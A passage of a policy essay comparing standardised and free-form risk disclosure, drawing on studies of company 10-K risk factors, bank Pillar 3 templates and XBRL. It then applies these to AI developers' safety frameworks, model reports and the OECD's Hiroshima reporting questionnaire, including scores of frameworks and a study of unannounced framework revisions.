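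Authors can use free text to explain what their figures mean, but they can also use it to mislead. Tang and colleagues cite a trial that compared the painkiller rofecoxib with naproxen. The published report presented naproxen as having a protective effect, which obscured rofecoxib's risk to the heart.

Standard labels can also hide a danger. *Duty to Warn* describes a study of the clinical study reports for four antidepressants, in which some adverse events were labelled "emotional lability" or "worsening depression" although the written accounts of these events clearly described suicide attempts. Anyone who only counted the labels would have missed the suicide attempts, so a regulator that collects tick-box data on AI incidents also needs a written account of each incident and staff to read it.

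## Studies of company risk disclosures and bank reports

Companies with shares listed in the United States include both standardised and free-form disclosures in their annual report, the Form 10-K. The financial statements follow shared accounting rules, but companies describe their most significant risks in their own words in the risk-factor section, Item 1A. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, has required this section since 2005 but doesn't require companies to estimate how likely a risk is or how much it would cost.

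Comparing accounts with Item 1A doesn't isolate the effect of format, because accounts mostly record the past and Item 1A mostly concerns the future. But investors trade on what they read, so researchers can check whether a disclosure changed anyone's behaviour, which they could not do in the medical studies.

Standardised figures can also reveal a risk that a company never describes. The Altman Z-score, for instance, combines several financial ratios into a measure of bankruptcy risk. An outsider can calculate it for thousands of companies because they all report the figures it uses in the same way.

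### Whether companies describe the risks they face

Critics expected little from Item 1A. In 2005, Tom Taulli, an analyst of new share offerings, said that risk factors were "almost meant not to be read, or relied upon". Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2013) quote him in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* and give the example of the gunmaker Remington Arms, which warned investors about economic downturns, the weather and "other Acts of God".

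They then tested the criticism on 9,076 annual reports from 2005 to 2008. They sorted more than 300 risk-related terms into five groups: financial, tax, legal, other risks to the whole economy, and other risks to the individual company. The mix of terms depended on a company's circumstances, which it should not if companies were only copying boilerplate. They estimated that a company with debts worth half its assets devoted about seven percentage points more of its risk terms to financial risks than a similar company with no debt. On average, financial risks accounted for 13% of risk terms.

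Other links were much weaker. One was with beta, which measures how strongly a company's shares move with the market. The share of terms about economy-wide risks averaged 36%, and it was only about one percentage point higher for a company with a beta of 2 than for one with a beta of 1, which is a large difference in beta.

These results show that Item 1A is not pure boilerplate, but they don't show that it reveals new risks. Investors can already see a company's debts in its accounts, so they learn little when an indebted company writes at length about debt.

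Campbell and colleagues came closer to measuring discovery in a second test, which looked at disclosure beyond what a company's known characteristics would predict. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of disclosure was associated with a beta about 2.5% higher over the following year and share prices about 1.9% more volatile. Longer-than-expected disclosures were also associated with lower share returns around the filing date. The effects are small, but investors seem to have learned some bad news from the text.

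Fear of lawsuits may explain why companies disclosed information about their risks. In 2011, Credit Suisse paid $70 million to settle a claim that it had concealed its exposure to mortgage-backed securities. The lead plaintiff had relied heavily on an SEC letter that criticised, among other things, the bank's risk-factor section. This fits the theory that free text is more informative when omissions are costly.

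### Specific wording and its readers

In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) tested whether specific wording makes the risk-factor section more useful. Their software counted the names of people, places and organisations, along with percentages, sums of money, dates and times, and divided the total by the number of words. A sentence that named Microsoft as a supplier would score higher than one that mentioned only "a supplier". Students also rated 94 of the disclosures, and their ratings correlated at 0.51 with the software's scores.

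The measure is crude. It excludes plain counts, so the 30 in the ambulance service's "alert at 30 cases" would not add to the score, but an irrelevant date would.

Hope and colleagues studied 14,865 annual reports filed from 2006 to 2011 and found that share prices moved more in the three days around filing when the risk section was more specific. A typical (one standard deviation) increase in specificity went with an extra movement of 0.08 percentage points, up or down, while the average movement was 4%. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $8 million on top of $400 million. They also matched the companies' 2006 specificity scores with share prices from 2001 to 2004, before the section was compulsory, and found no relationship. This makes it less likely that the companies with specific risk sections are simply those whose shares always react strongly to annual reports.

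Their other test used valuations by Morgan Stanley analysts, who had to give an optimistic, a central and a pessimistic figure for each company. A good analyst should leave a wider gap between the optimistic and pessimistic figures when a company's future is harder to predict. In 627 cases, the researchers compared companies in the most specific fifth with those in the least specific fifth. A wider gap predicted a larger error in the central figure for the specific companies, so the analysts had some idea of where they might be wrong, but it didn't for the vague companies.

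This is some of the best evidence for well-written free text, because it concerns readers' understanding of risk as well as their reactions. However, companies with simpler risks may find it easier to be specific. Utilities and mining companies scored highly, for example, although the researchers adjusted for industry.

The results are less encouraging for AI. Companies that spent more on research and development wrote less specifically, probably to avoid helping competitors. Specific wording detectably affected the market only among companies that reported no research spending, although the difference between these companies and the rest was not statistically clear for share prices. AI developers spend heavily on research and have many secrets to protect, so they are more like the companies whose free text was least useful.

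Numbers mattered more than names, and the effects were clearest for sums of money and dates. A regulator could therefore get much of the benefit of specificity by requiring a few figures and leaving the explanation to the developer.

Specific wording can also reassure readers. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* reports experiments in which people became more willing to invest when a company was specific about a risk's causes, and less willing when it was specific about the consequences. An AI developer could exploit this by explaining in detail how a failure might arise while staying vague about how many people it would hurt.

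### How much of the text is boilerplate

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, measured boilerplate in 75,991 annual reports from 1996 to 2013. They counted a sentence as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that at least 75% of companies used that year. They also counted a sentence as "sticky" if it repeated an eight-word phrase from the same company's previous report.

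The median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000, and the amounts of boilerplate and sticky text roughly tripled. Dyer and colleagues attribute most of the growth to new rules on risk factors, internal controls (a company's checks on its own accounts) and fair values (estimates of what assets would sell for). The table gives the median for each topic.

| Topic | Share of words in boilerplate sentences | Share in sentences with text from last year | Names, dates, amounts and similar details per 1,000 words | Informative numbers per 1,000 words |
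|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors | 29% | 86% | 14 | 1.3 |
| Internal controls | 87% | 90% | 26 | 4.3 |
| Fair values and write-downs | 36% | 84% | 19 | 6.2 |
| Topics unrelated to compliance | 23% | 65% | 54 | 18.9 |

The text on internal controls contains by far the most boilerplate, which Dyer and colleagues find unsurprising because the rules are fairly specific about what companies must disclose. Companies have more freedom when describing risk factors, and that text contains much less boilerplate, but it is vague, includes very few numbers and changes little from year to year. Neither the near-identical text nor the vague text is a good argument against fixed fields for figures, because a company that copied another's alert threshold or false alarm rate would be making a claim that an inspector could check.

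The table probably makes risk factors look vaguer than they are. The researchers' software sorted paragraphs by vocabulary, so it may have counted a detailed warning about a drug trial as text about drug trials rather than as a risk factor, even if it appeared in Item 1A. The boilerplate measure has a similar problem, because a sentence describing a unique danger would count as boilerplate if it ended with a stock phrase about harm to the business.

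Dyer and colleagues also split companies by how volatile their share prices were. The riskiest fifth had already written a lot about risk before 2005 and added relatively little when the section became compulsory. The safest fifth added much more, and their text was more generic and repetitive. The rule therefore added the most text where there was probably the least to report. The riskiest companies had disclosed without being required to, unlike the guarded developer in the theory section, which stays silent because it has bad news. The threat of lawsuits may have persuaded them to do so.

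Fair values were an exception. Companies with many intangible assets, which are hard to value, increased their disclosures by more than twice as much as companies with few. A requirement that depends on how much an issue matters to a company may therefore produce less filler than one that makes every company write about the same topic.

In a published response, *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, Miller (2017) advises caution about drawing strong conclusions from any one of these findings. Dyer and colleagues measured the text's characteristics, not its usefulness, and they point out that standard wording could even help readers notice an unusual disclosure.

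### Information that fades or goes unnoticed

The favourable results may also be out of date. *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (Beatty, Cheng and Zhang, 2019) found that share, option and bond markets reacted to unexpected risk disclosures from 2006 to 2008, but reacted significantly less from 2009 to 2014. The link between the disclosures and companies' future bankruptcy risk, as measured by the Altman Z-score, also weakened.

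This helps reconcile the studies. Campbell and colleagues' sample ends in 2008, before the decline. Hope and colleagues' sample runs to 2011, but they tested whether specific disclosures were more informative than vague ones. That could be true even as the average disclosure got worse.

Beatty and colleagues traced the decline mainly to newly added risks rather than to repetition. Companies may have begun adding risks for legal protection. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, explain that the section may count as "meaningful cautionary language" under a US law that shields companies' forecasts from lawsuits. A company that wants this protection has a reason to list every risk it can think of, the kind of over-disclosure Grossman warned about.

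Other research suggests that company reports contain useful information that readers miss. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) compared the wording of companies' successive quarterly and annual reports. An investor who bought shares in companies whose wording had changed little, and bet against those whose wording had changed a lot, would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than the strategy's risks would explain. Changes also predicted bankruptcies and lower future profits. Yet share prices did not react when the reports came out, which suggests that investors had not noticed the changes.

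Changes to the risk-factor section were even more informative than changes to the management's discussion of results, according to *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American economics research organisation. One of the simple measures the summary describes counted the fewest edits needed to turn one year's text into the next year's, so inserting the word "worldwide" counted as one edit.

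Repetitive text has the unexpected benefit of making changes easier to spot, but someone still has to look for them. A regulator could do this by running the same software on each new version of a safety framework, which would also catch changes the developer had not announced.

Readers may react faster when a company points out what has changed. Quarterly reports require updates only for material changes in risk factors, so an update indicates that a risk has changed materially. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that companies with updates had significantly lower share returns around the filing date. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* links larger changes in individual risk factors to lower uncertainty about how risky a company is. It also found that tracking individual risks revealed things that overall word counts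 missed. An AI template could require a field for what has changed since the last version and why, which would take little effort to complete.

### The 2020 reform

The SEC revised its rules for the risk factors section in 2020. Companies must now group their risks under relevant headings and put generic risks at the end under "General Risk Factors". If the section is longer than 15 pages, they must also provide a summary of up to two pages.

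The new rules standardise part of the structure but not the contents. A company still decides which risks to include, and it doesn't have to give the probability or cost of any of them. The heading for generic risks may be the most useful change, because it makes companies label their own boilerplate. But a company could put a serious risk under that heading, and readers who had learned to skip that part would miss it.

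The samples used by Hope, Dyer, Beatty and their colleagues all end by 2014, so none of these large studies can show whether the reform worked. A summary could help with the inattention that Cohen and colleagues found, but it can't reveal a risk that the full section omits.

The American Accounting Association's *Do Risk Summaries Actually Help Investors Understand Financial Risks?* describes a study of risk summaries and an alternative to them, which is to add two-way links between each risk and the related lines in the accounts. Such links would suit AI model reports well. If a developer had to link each claim about a danger to a test result, readers could quickly find the claims without one.

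### Tagging the accounts

Since 2009, the SEC has phased in a requirement for companies to label the figures in their accounts in a machine-readable format called XBRL. Each figure gets a tag from a standard list, such as "revenue", so software can collect the same item from thousands of reports. Dyer and colleagues cite research by Blankespoor which found that companies disclosed more figures after XBRL arrived, apparently because readers could process them more easily.

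If no standard tag fits, a company can create its own. This lets it report something unusual accurately, but software can't match the figure with other companies' figures. Suppose ten companies report the same kind of cost. If they all use the same tag, a reader can compare 45 pairs of companies. If three use their own tags, the other seven form only 21 comparable pairs, so custom tags at 30% of the companies remove more than half of the comparisons.

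The EU's electronic format for company accounts makes companies link most custom tags to the closest broader item on the standard list. This is better than banning custom tags, which would force companies to put unusual items into categories that don't fit. An AI developer could similarly name the standard category of danger that an unusual test belongs to. Readers could then find the test alongside other developers' tests, even if the scores weren't directly comparable.

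### Pillar 3, a mixed format for banks

Bank regulators have built a format that mixes standardised and bespoke elements on a large scale. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for banks. Pillar 3 of its framework covers what banks must tell the public about their risks and their capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses). The original version mostly listed what banks had to disclose. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Committee concluded that this version had failed to help readers identify banks' main risks early or compare banks.

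The Basel Committee's *Revised Pillar 3 disclosure requirements*, published in January 2015, divides information by how essential it is for judging whether a bank has enough capital. Essential figures go into fixed templates. Banks can choose their own layout for useful but less central information if they give a similar level of detail. They must also add commentary explaining at least the significant changes since the previous report.

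In one fixed template, banks sort their loans into set bands by the estimated chance that the borrower will default, such as 0.25% to 0.5%. For each band, they report the size of the loans, the average expected loss after a default, and the risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital the bank needs. A reader can then compare how two banks treat loans that they consider equally risky. The layout is flexible when banks compare predicted default rates with actual ones.

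Banks can leave out rows that don't apply to them, but they can't renumber the others. They can also omit requested information that they consider meaningless for their readers, but they must explain why. Senior managers must attest in writing that the bank prepared the disclosures under a board-approved process. AI regulators could copy all these rules. The duty to explain omissions is especially useful, for the same reason as the "not tested" box.

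Even when banks fill in the same fields, their figures can mean different things, because many banks estimate the chance of default with their own models. In 2013, the Basel Committee published a study in which 32 large banks assessed the same hypothetical loans. Their estimates differed enough to move some banks' capital ratios by up to two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark. A bank with an optimistic model could therefore complete every field correctly and still look safer than a more cautious competitor.

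The Committee later added templates in which banks report the results of their own models beside those of a standard method. Each bank can still use the measure that suits it, and readers can see how much difference that choice makes. This may be the most useful idea in Pillar 3 for AI. A developer could report the results of its own test for a dangerous ability beside those of a standard test and explain any large gap between them.

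Even with better templates, readers can miss a coming failure. Credit Suisse reported a core capital ratio of 14.1% for the end of 2022, well above its required minimum. Less than three months later, after customers had withdrawn huge sums, the Swiss authorities arranged its takeover by UBS. The capital ratio did not measure whether depositors would lose confidence. One failure can't show whether Pillar 3 works overall, but in this case readers had a complete, comparable document and still got little warning of the main danger.

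### What a market reaction can show

When a share price moves after a company files a report, an investor has probably learned something from it, which completeness scores can't show. The price also combines the judgements of many readers, including some who would profit from spotting a risk that others missed.

The absence of a reaction is harder to interpret, because investors may have already known about the risk or may not have been paying attention. Silicon Valley Bank's accounts for the end of 2022 gave both the book value and the market value of the bonds it planned to hold until they matured. The gap was about $15 billion, nearly as much as the bank's equity of about $16 billion, and the accounts for the previous September had shown a similar gap. Although this warning had been available in a standard accounting field for months, too few people acted on it before March 2023, when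 depositors panicked and the bank collapsed within days.

Share prices are also a poor measure of harm to the public. If a company discloses a fault that could cause $1 billion of damage to the public, but investors expect the company to pay only $50 million of it, the share price should reflect the $50 million. The gap between the total damage and the company's share of it could be far larger for the catastrophic harms that AI safety frameworks cover.

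AI safety documents are hard to judge by how markets respond. For a large technology company, a model report covers one product among many, and news about sales could easily outweigh a worrying safety result. Investors might even welcome evidence of a dangerous ability if it suggested the model was more powerful than they had thought. Regulators and outside researchers care about the relevant harms, but they do not lose money when they overlook one.

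An insurer that covered a developer's liability would come closer, since it would have to pay for some of the harm to others. To set prices, it would probably want the same basic figures from every developer, plus the freedom to ask about anything unusual. But no insurer could cover the full cost of a catastrophe.

Researchers could instead adapt Hope and colleagues' test of analysts. They could give one group of experts a report that follows a template and another group a bespoke report on the same AI system, then ask both groups to predict how the system would perform in tests that neither report mentions. The better format would be the one whose readers made more accurate predictions, especially about the system's worst failures.

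## Safety frameworks measured against a common list

Like Item 1A, AI companies' first safety frameworks were largely free-form. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

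The largest developers must now publish a framework by law but have no set template to follow, so outside researchers have drawn up common lists and compared the frameworks with them. Most companies did not write their frameworks to fit these lists, so the results give some idea of what developers leave out when they choose the contents themselves.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks against an unusually detailed list of 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process, with each area worth a quarter of the total. Scores ranged from 0% for a criterion the framework did not mention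 to 100% for an exemplary answer, and a firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "may consider". The researchers published their reasons for each of the 780 scores.

The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company copying its peers' best answer to every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median | Highest score | Copying the best answer to each criterion |
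|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column is useful because a company can't easily call a commitment impractical if a competitor has already made it. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for its committee of managers responsible for AI risk, while most other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, scored 0%. Someone who read only Anthropic's framework might not have noticed that it described no such committee.

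For 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored highest. However, SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%, so the comparison is not entirely independent. Companies with less capable models may also find it easy to make promises they are unlikely to have to act on.

The frameworks often lacked numbers where they would have been most useful. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds for dangerous abilities. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much help a model would have to give. None scored above 10% for numerical safeguard targets, such as a limit on how often users can trick the model into giving forbidden answers. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but did not state what probability of such harm it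 would accept. These commitments are vague in the same way as the ambulance developer's promise to "act on significant increases".

### Looking for unknown risks

The frameworks also did badly on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% and the other three scored at most 10%. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but none of them described a process for finding such risks. These results weaken one possible argument for bespoke formats, which is that free-form documents can reveal dangers that no list contains.

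The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, included a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk, but the second version did not. Meta scored 75% for its plans to update its assessments with new risks found after release, while ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on that criterion.

Although companies were free to write about anything, most did not promise to look for unexpected risks. This weakens the case for free text, but it doesn't show that a template would do better, since the same companies have not filled one in. Stelling and colleagues could see the gap because their list had an item for it, and a regulator could use a form to ask companies how they will look for risks outside their existing categories. A company could answer with boilerplate, so an inspector would also need to ask what the search had found.

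Companies' freedom to write their own frameworks slightly widened the range of known harms covered. Cohere's framework includes child sexual exploitation, insecure code and unlawful discrimination, which most of the others leave out. But it excludes nuclear weapons and AI systems that copy themselves, because Cohere considered the research on these risks immature. SaferAI's list concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control, so a company that focuses on other harms will lose some marks. This can't fully explain Cohere's low total, because the company also scored only 7% for governance.

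All these scores are for published promises. A company may search for unknown risks without having promised to, and Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming as early as 2022. A company may also break its promises. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework described a process but did not judge its quality, so a company could earn marks for a threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model.

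Stelling and colleagues also chose the benchmark themselves. It comes from an earlier paper that some of them helped write, and they describe it as aspirational. A different list can produce a very different ranking. They scored Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%, but on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers other safety practices, Meta scored 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

### Scores for superseded frameworks

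Half of the twelve companies have since replaced the version of their framework that Stelling and colleagues scored. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the public versions of all twelve frameworks and lists their dates.

| Company | Version scored | Latest version Zhu collected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | April 2026 |
| Meta | February 2025 | April 2026 |
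| Microsoft | February 2025 | February 2026 |
| Naver | June 2024 | July 2026 |
| xAI | August 2025 | June 2026 |

Some high scores were for commitments that companies have since dropped. Naver scored 90% for promising to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold, but the 2026 version of its framework dropped that schedule. Anthropic scored 100% for scheduling evaluations by both time and growth in computing power. Version 3.0 of its framework, from February 2026, removed the computing-power trigger and the company's promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind.

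The 54% score for copying every best answer is also out of date, because it included Anthropic's 100%. The ranking describes the frameworks of 2025, and some companies may now deserve higher or lower scores.

### Changes that companies do not announce

A reader looking for changes in a framework will probably start with the company's own account, such as a changelog or blog post. Zhu measured how much these accounts leave out by tracing 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven companies. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for instance, a commitment's scope, threshold or strength (such as a move from "will" to "may").

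Zhu then compared each material change with what the company had published about the revision. A change counted as announced if a reader could learn from the company's account that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It counted as partially announced if the account named the commitment, or the kind of commitment, but not how it had changed. All other changes counted as silent. For example, Microsoft's changelog mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" for its framework but not that reviews would go from every six months to at least every twelve, so Zhu counted this change as partially announced.

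The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

- Strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu left it out of the calculation. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes. Companies announced 140 of them, partially announced 134 and did not mention 118. The strict rate is therefore (118 + 134) ÷ 392, or 64%, and the lenient rate is 118 ÷ 392, or 30%. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the two rates to 71% and 43%.

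One of the partially announced changes was to Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The old version referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The new version dropped the number and the dates, which made the threshold much harder to check, though the company's announcement described its definitions as "sharpened".

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share falls to 48% if the 173 commitments that companies added are included. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another.

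Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies were about as likely to hint at a weakening as at a strengthening, but less likely to state explicitly what had changed when they weakened a commitment.

Itemised lists of changes did a little better than prose, with failure rates of 61% and 70% on the strict test, although eight pairs are too few to rule out chance. Writing more did not help much. Anthropic published about 14,000 words on version 3.0, and 67% of the changes failed the strict test. Google DeepMind's account of its April 2026 revision had 358 words and six items, and its failure rate of 48% was the lowest of the eight, though it had fewer changes to explain.

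A marked-up version, or redline, shows every addition and deletion. Anthropic has published one for five of its revisions but not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu traced one of these five revisions in full and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. Judged by Anthropic's written accounts alone, two of those changes would have counted as silent under the strict standard. But readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter and whether each one weakens a commitment.

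Zhu therefore proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. Current rules in California and the EU require companies to explain their revisions, but not to identify each commitment that has changed. Requiring this list would standardise a small part of the documents while leaving companies free to choose their own commitments.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because AI models did much of the coding. Claude, Anthropic's model, made the first pass through the 710 commitments. Zhu reviewed 244 of them individually and later re-examined the 249 that repeat runs coded differently. The second coders were also Claude models, which is a concern because the study includes Anthropic's framework. No other person coded the changes independently.

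Two of these models coded a sample of fifty commitments and agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material. Their agreement with Zhu on whether the company had announced a change was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual minimum for tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partially announced.

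The strict rate was fairly stable in the sample, at 52% and 55% with the two models' codes and 58% with Zhu's. The lenient rate was less stable. It fell from 53% to 30% as Zhu resolved the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. It seems safe to conclude that companies' accounts fail to clearly identify at least half of the material changes. A reader who relied on the accounts would often miss a change in what a company had promised to do about a danger, though this doesn't mean the companies were hiding dangers.

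### Shared topics and shared wording

Although companies chose their own formats, their frameworks cover much the same topics. METR looked for nine elements in the twelve frameworks, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities, protection of model weights and conditions for halting development. All twelve described some form of accountability and a plan for updating the framework. The least common element, found in seven frameworks, was an effort to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Together, the frameworks contained 89 of a possible 108 elements, or 82%.

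The median score in Stelling and colleagues' study was only 18%, largely because they scored how thoroughly each framework covered a topic, while METR recorded whether it did so at all. METR found that nine frameworks covered how often the company would evaluate its models. But only five of the twelve scored above 10% for this in Stelling and colleagues' study, so at least four of METR's nine covered the topic but included almost no schedule. A regulator that checks frameworks against a list of topics, like the list in California's law, could easily end up with documents that cover nearly every topic but contain very little information.

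The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also found that frameworks describe similar approaches but differ in how they define risk levels, how often they call for evaluations and how large a safety margin they leave. Shared vocabulary can make these differences hard to see. In the versions METR compared, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had a threshold for models that help people create biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI measured that help against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compared it with having no generative AI. The same model could therefore cross one threshold and not the other.

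*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes companies' thresholds as ad hoc and proposes a common minimum for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, with a shared way of measuring each. For automated AI research, the proposed minimum already covers the language that all three major companies use, so agreement on that threshold might be fairly easy. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

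METR has also written a public-domain template that companies can copy, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). It mainly follows the EU code and combines ready-made sentences with bracketed gaps for the company to fill in. One of its thresholds applies to a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. If several companies adopted that threshold and used the same challenges, readers could compare their results directly.

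Other sentences in the draft, such as a statement that the company reviews risks to public health and safety, would be boilerplate in any framework. Copying is therefore more useful for measures than for general descriptions. Even a precise threshold could be wrong for a particular company, and METR warns that the safeguards in its draft may not be sufficient. METR's *Published company policies* describes its example frameworks as "illustrative only".

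It is unclear how much companies have copied from METR or from each other. Researchers could find out with the phrase-matching that Dyer and colleagues used on annual reports, although twelve frameworks would be a small sample.

A shared standard can also lead a company to weaken a commitment. Microsoft said it made its reviews less frequent to "align with regulatory obligations", and the EU code requires a review at least every twelve months. One case doesn't show a trend, but regulators should expect some companies to treat a minimum as the target.

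### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7 countries have tried a mixed format in which every organisation gets the same questions and answers them freely. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that works on economic policy, runs this voluntary questionnaire as part of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 submissions from the first round, which opened in February 2025. It also draws on a survey of 110 people and interviews with some of those involved.

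The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections and no page limit. Submissions ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one mostly discussed specific models. Ema Lab, The University of Tokyo (2025), also found that the questions did not make clear whether they were about one system or the whole company, or whether the readers would be governments, clients or the public. Two companies could therefore answer the same question about different things, making their answers hard to compare.

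Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which also encouraged answers with little detail. Companies often replied that they had a policy without describing it. They rarely gave figures such as error rates, and most did not clearly distinguish their current practices from their plans. Some of the largest model developers, which had the most to report, mainly linked to their frameworks and system cards.

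OECD (2025) was more positive, reporting that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. But the study behind it, OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, relied on 20 of the same submissions, and Bogen and colleagues found most of the answers difficult to verify.

Bogen and colleagues recommend adding more specific sub-questions, examples of good answers and some quantitative measures to the open questions. The COBWEB experiment, which combined prompts with examples, supports the first two.

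The questionnaire may have been more useful to the companies that completed it than to outside readers. Bogen and colleagues found that the process can help an organisation clarify who is responsible for what and identify gaps in its policies, though such gaps don't necessarily mean that its model is dangerous.

According to the OECD paper *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, several participants strongly objected when researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo. Many companies argued that scores would have to allow for differences between business models. This is reasonable, because a consultancy and a model developer face different risks, but a company with weak answers also has a reason to resist scoring. The OECD has to take such objections seriously because participation is voluntary, and it warns that too much standardisation might put organisations off.

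The OECD nevertheless made the questionnaire more structured. OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May, with separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that use AI systems. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it, about twice as many as took part in the first round. They include Mistral AI, which had not published a safety framework by December 2025. These pledges suggest that more structure need not deter participants, though the OECD also made the new version simpler for small companies, and some organisations may not complete it as promised.

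The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* says the next review will cover reports submitted by 1 September 2026. If the review compares organisations that completed both versions, it could show whether more specific questions led them to give more specific answers.

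## Model reports and model cards compared item by item

Safety frameworks contain promises about testing, and model reports should contain the results. Researchers have also assessed these reports against checklists, mostly to see whether an outsider could understand the test scores.

### The original model card

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document to accompany an AI model, with sections on the model's intended uses, training data, performance and ethical considerations. Hugging Face adopted a version for the models on its website, but authors can leave sections empty.

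Weixin Liang and colleagues studied 32,111 of these cards in *What's documented in AI?* (2024). Card authors most often filled in the section on training, and least often those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. The last two are the sections a reader looking for dangers would most want. The optional template did little to get authors to disclose unwelcome facts, although researchers could count the sections left blank.

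*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had a model card, and 376 of the 500 had safety-specific fields. But much of the safety text was boilerplate, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no description of any testing. More popular models did not have more thorough cards, so users don't seem to put much pressure on developers to write better ones.

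### What STREAM asks for

The largest developers publish much longer reports, including tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a voluntary standard for reporting these tests. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- the threat that the test relates to
- how the test's makers wrote and graded it
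- how the testers drew out the model's abilities, known as elicitation
- the model's results
- how people do on the same test
- what the developer concluded

A report gets one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and nothing otherwise. STREAM also comes with a three-page template.

McCaslin and colleagues asked narrow questions to try to make box-ticking difficult. They preferred to ask about the question-writers' expertise and whether someone had independently reviewed the answer key, because a developer can answer "does it describe how the test was developed?" with almost anything. They also wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria.

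A developer can leave out details that would help an attacker if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body vouches for them in the report. Otherwise, the information must be in the report itself. For example, a developer gets no credit for a comparison with human performance that appears only in the paper that introduced the test, because readers could easily miss it there.

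STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report can meet the standard even if its tests are "highly flawed". For example, one criterion requires a report to state which scores would count as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In a sample answer, the developer decides in advance that a score below 60%, which is what a science undergraduate would get, is strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skills. Another developer could set the threshold at 95%, give a poor reason and still meet the criterion, though readers would at least have a specific claim to dispute.

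### Three reports from spring 2025

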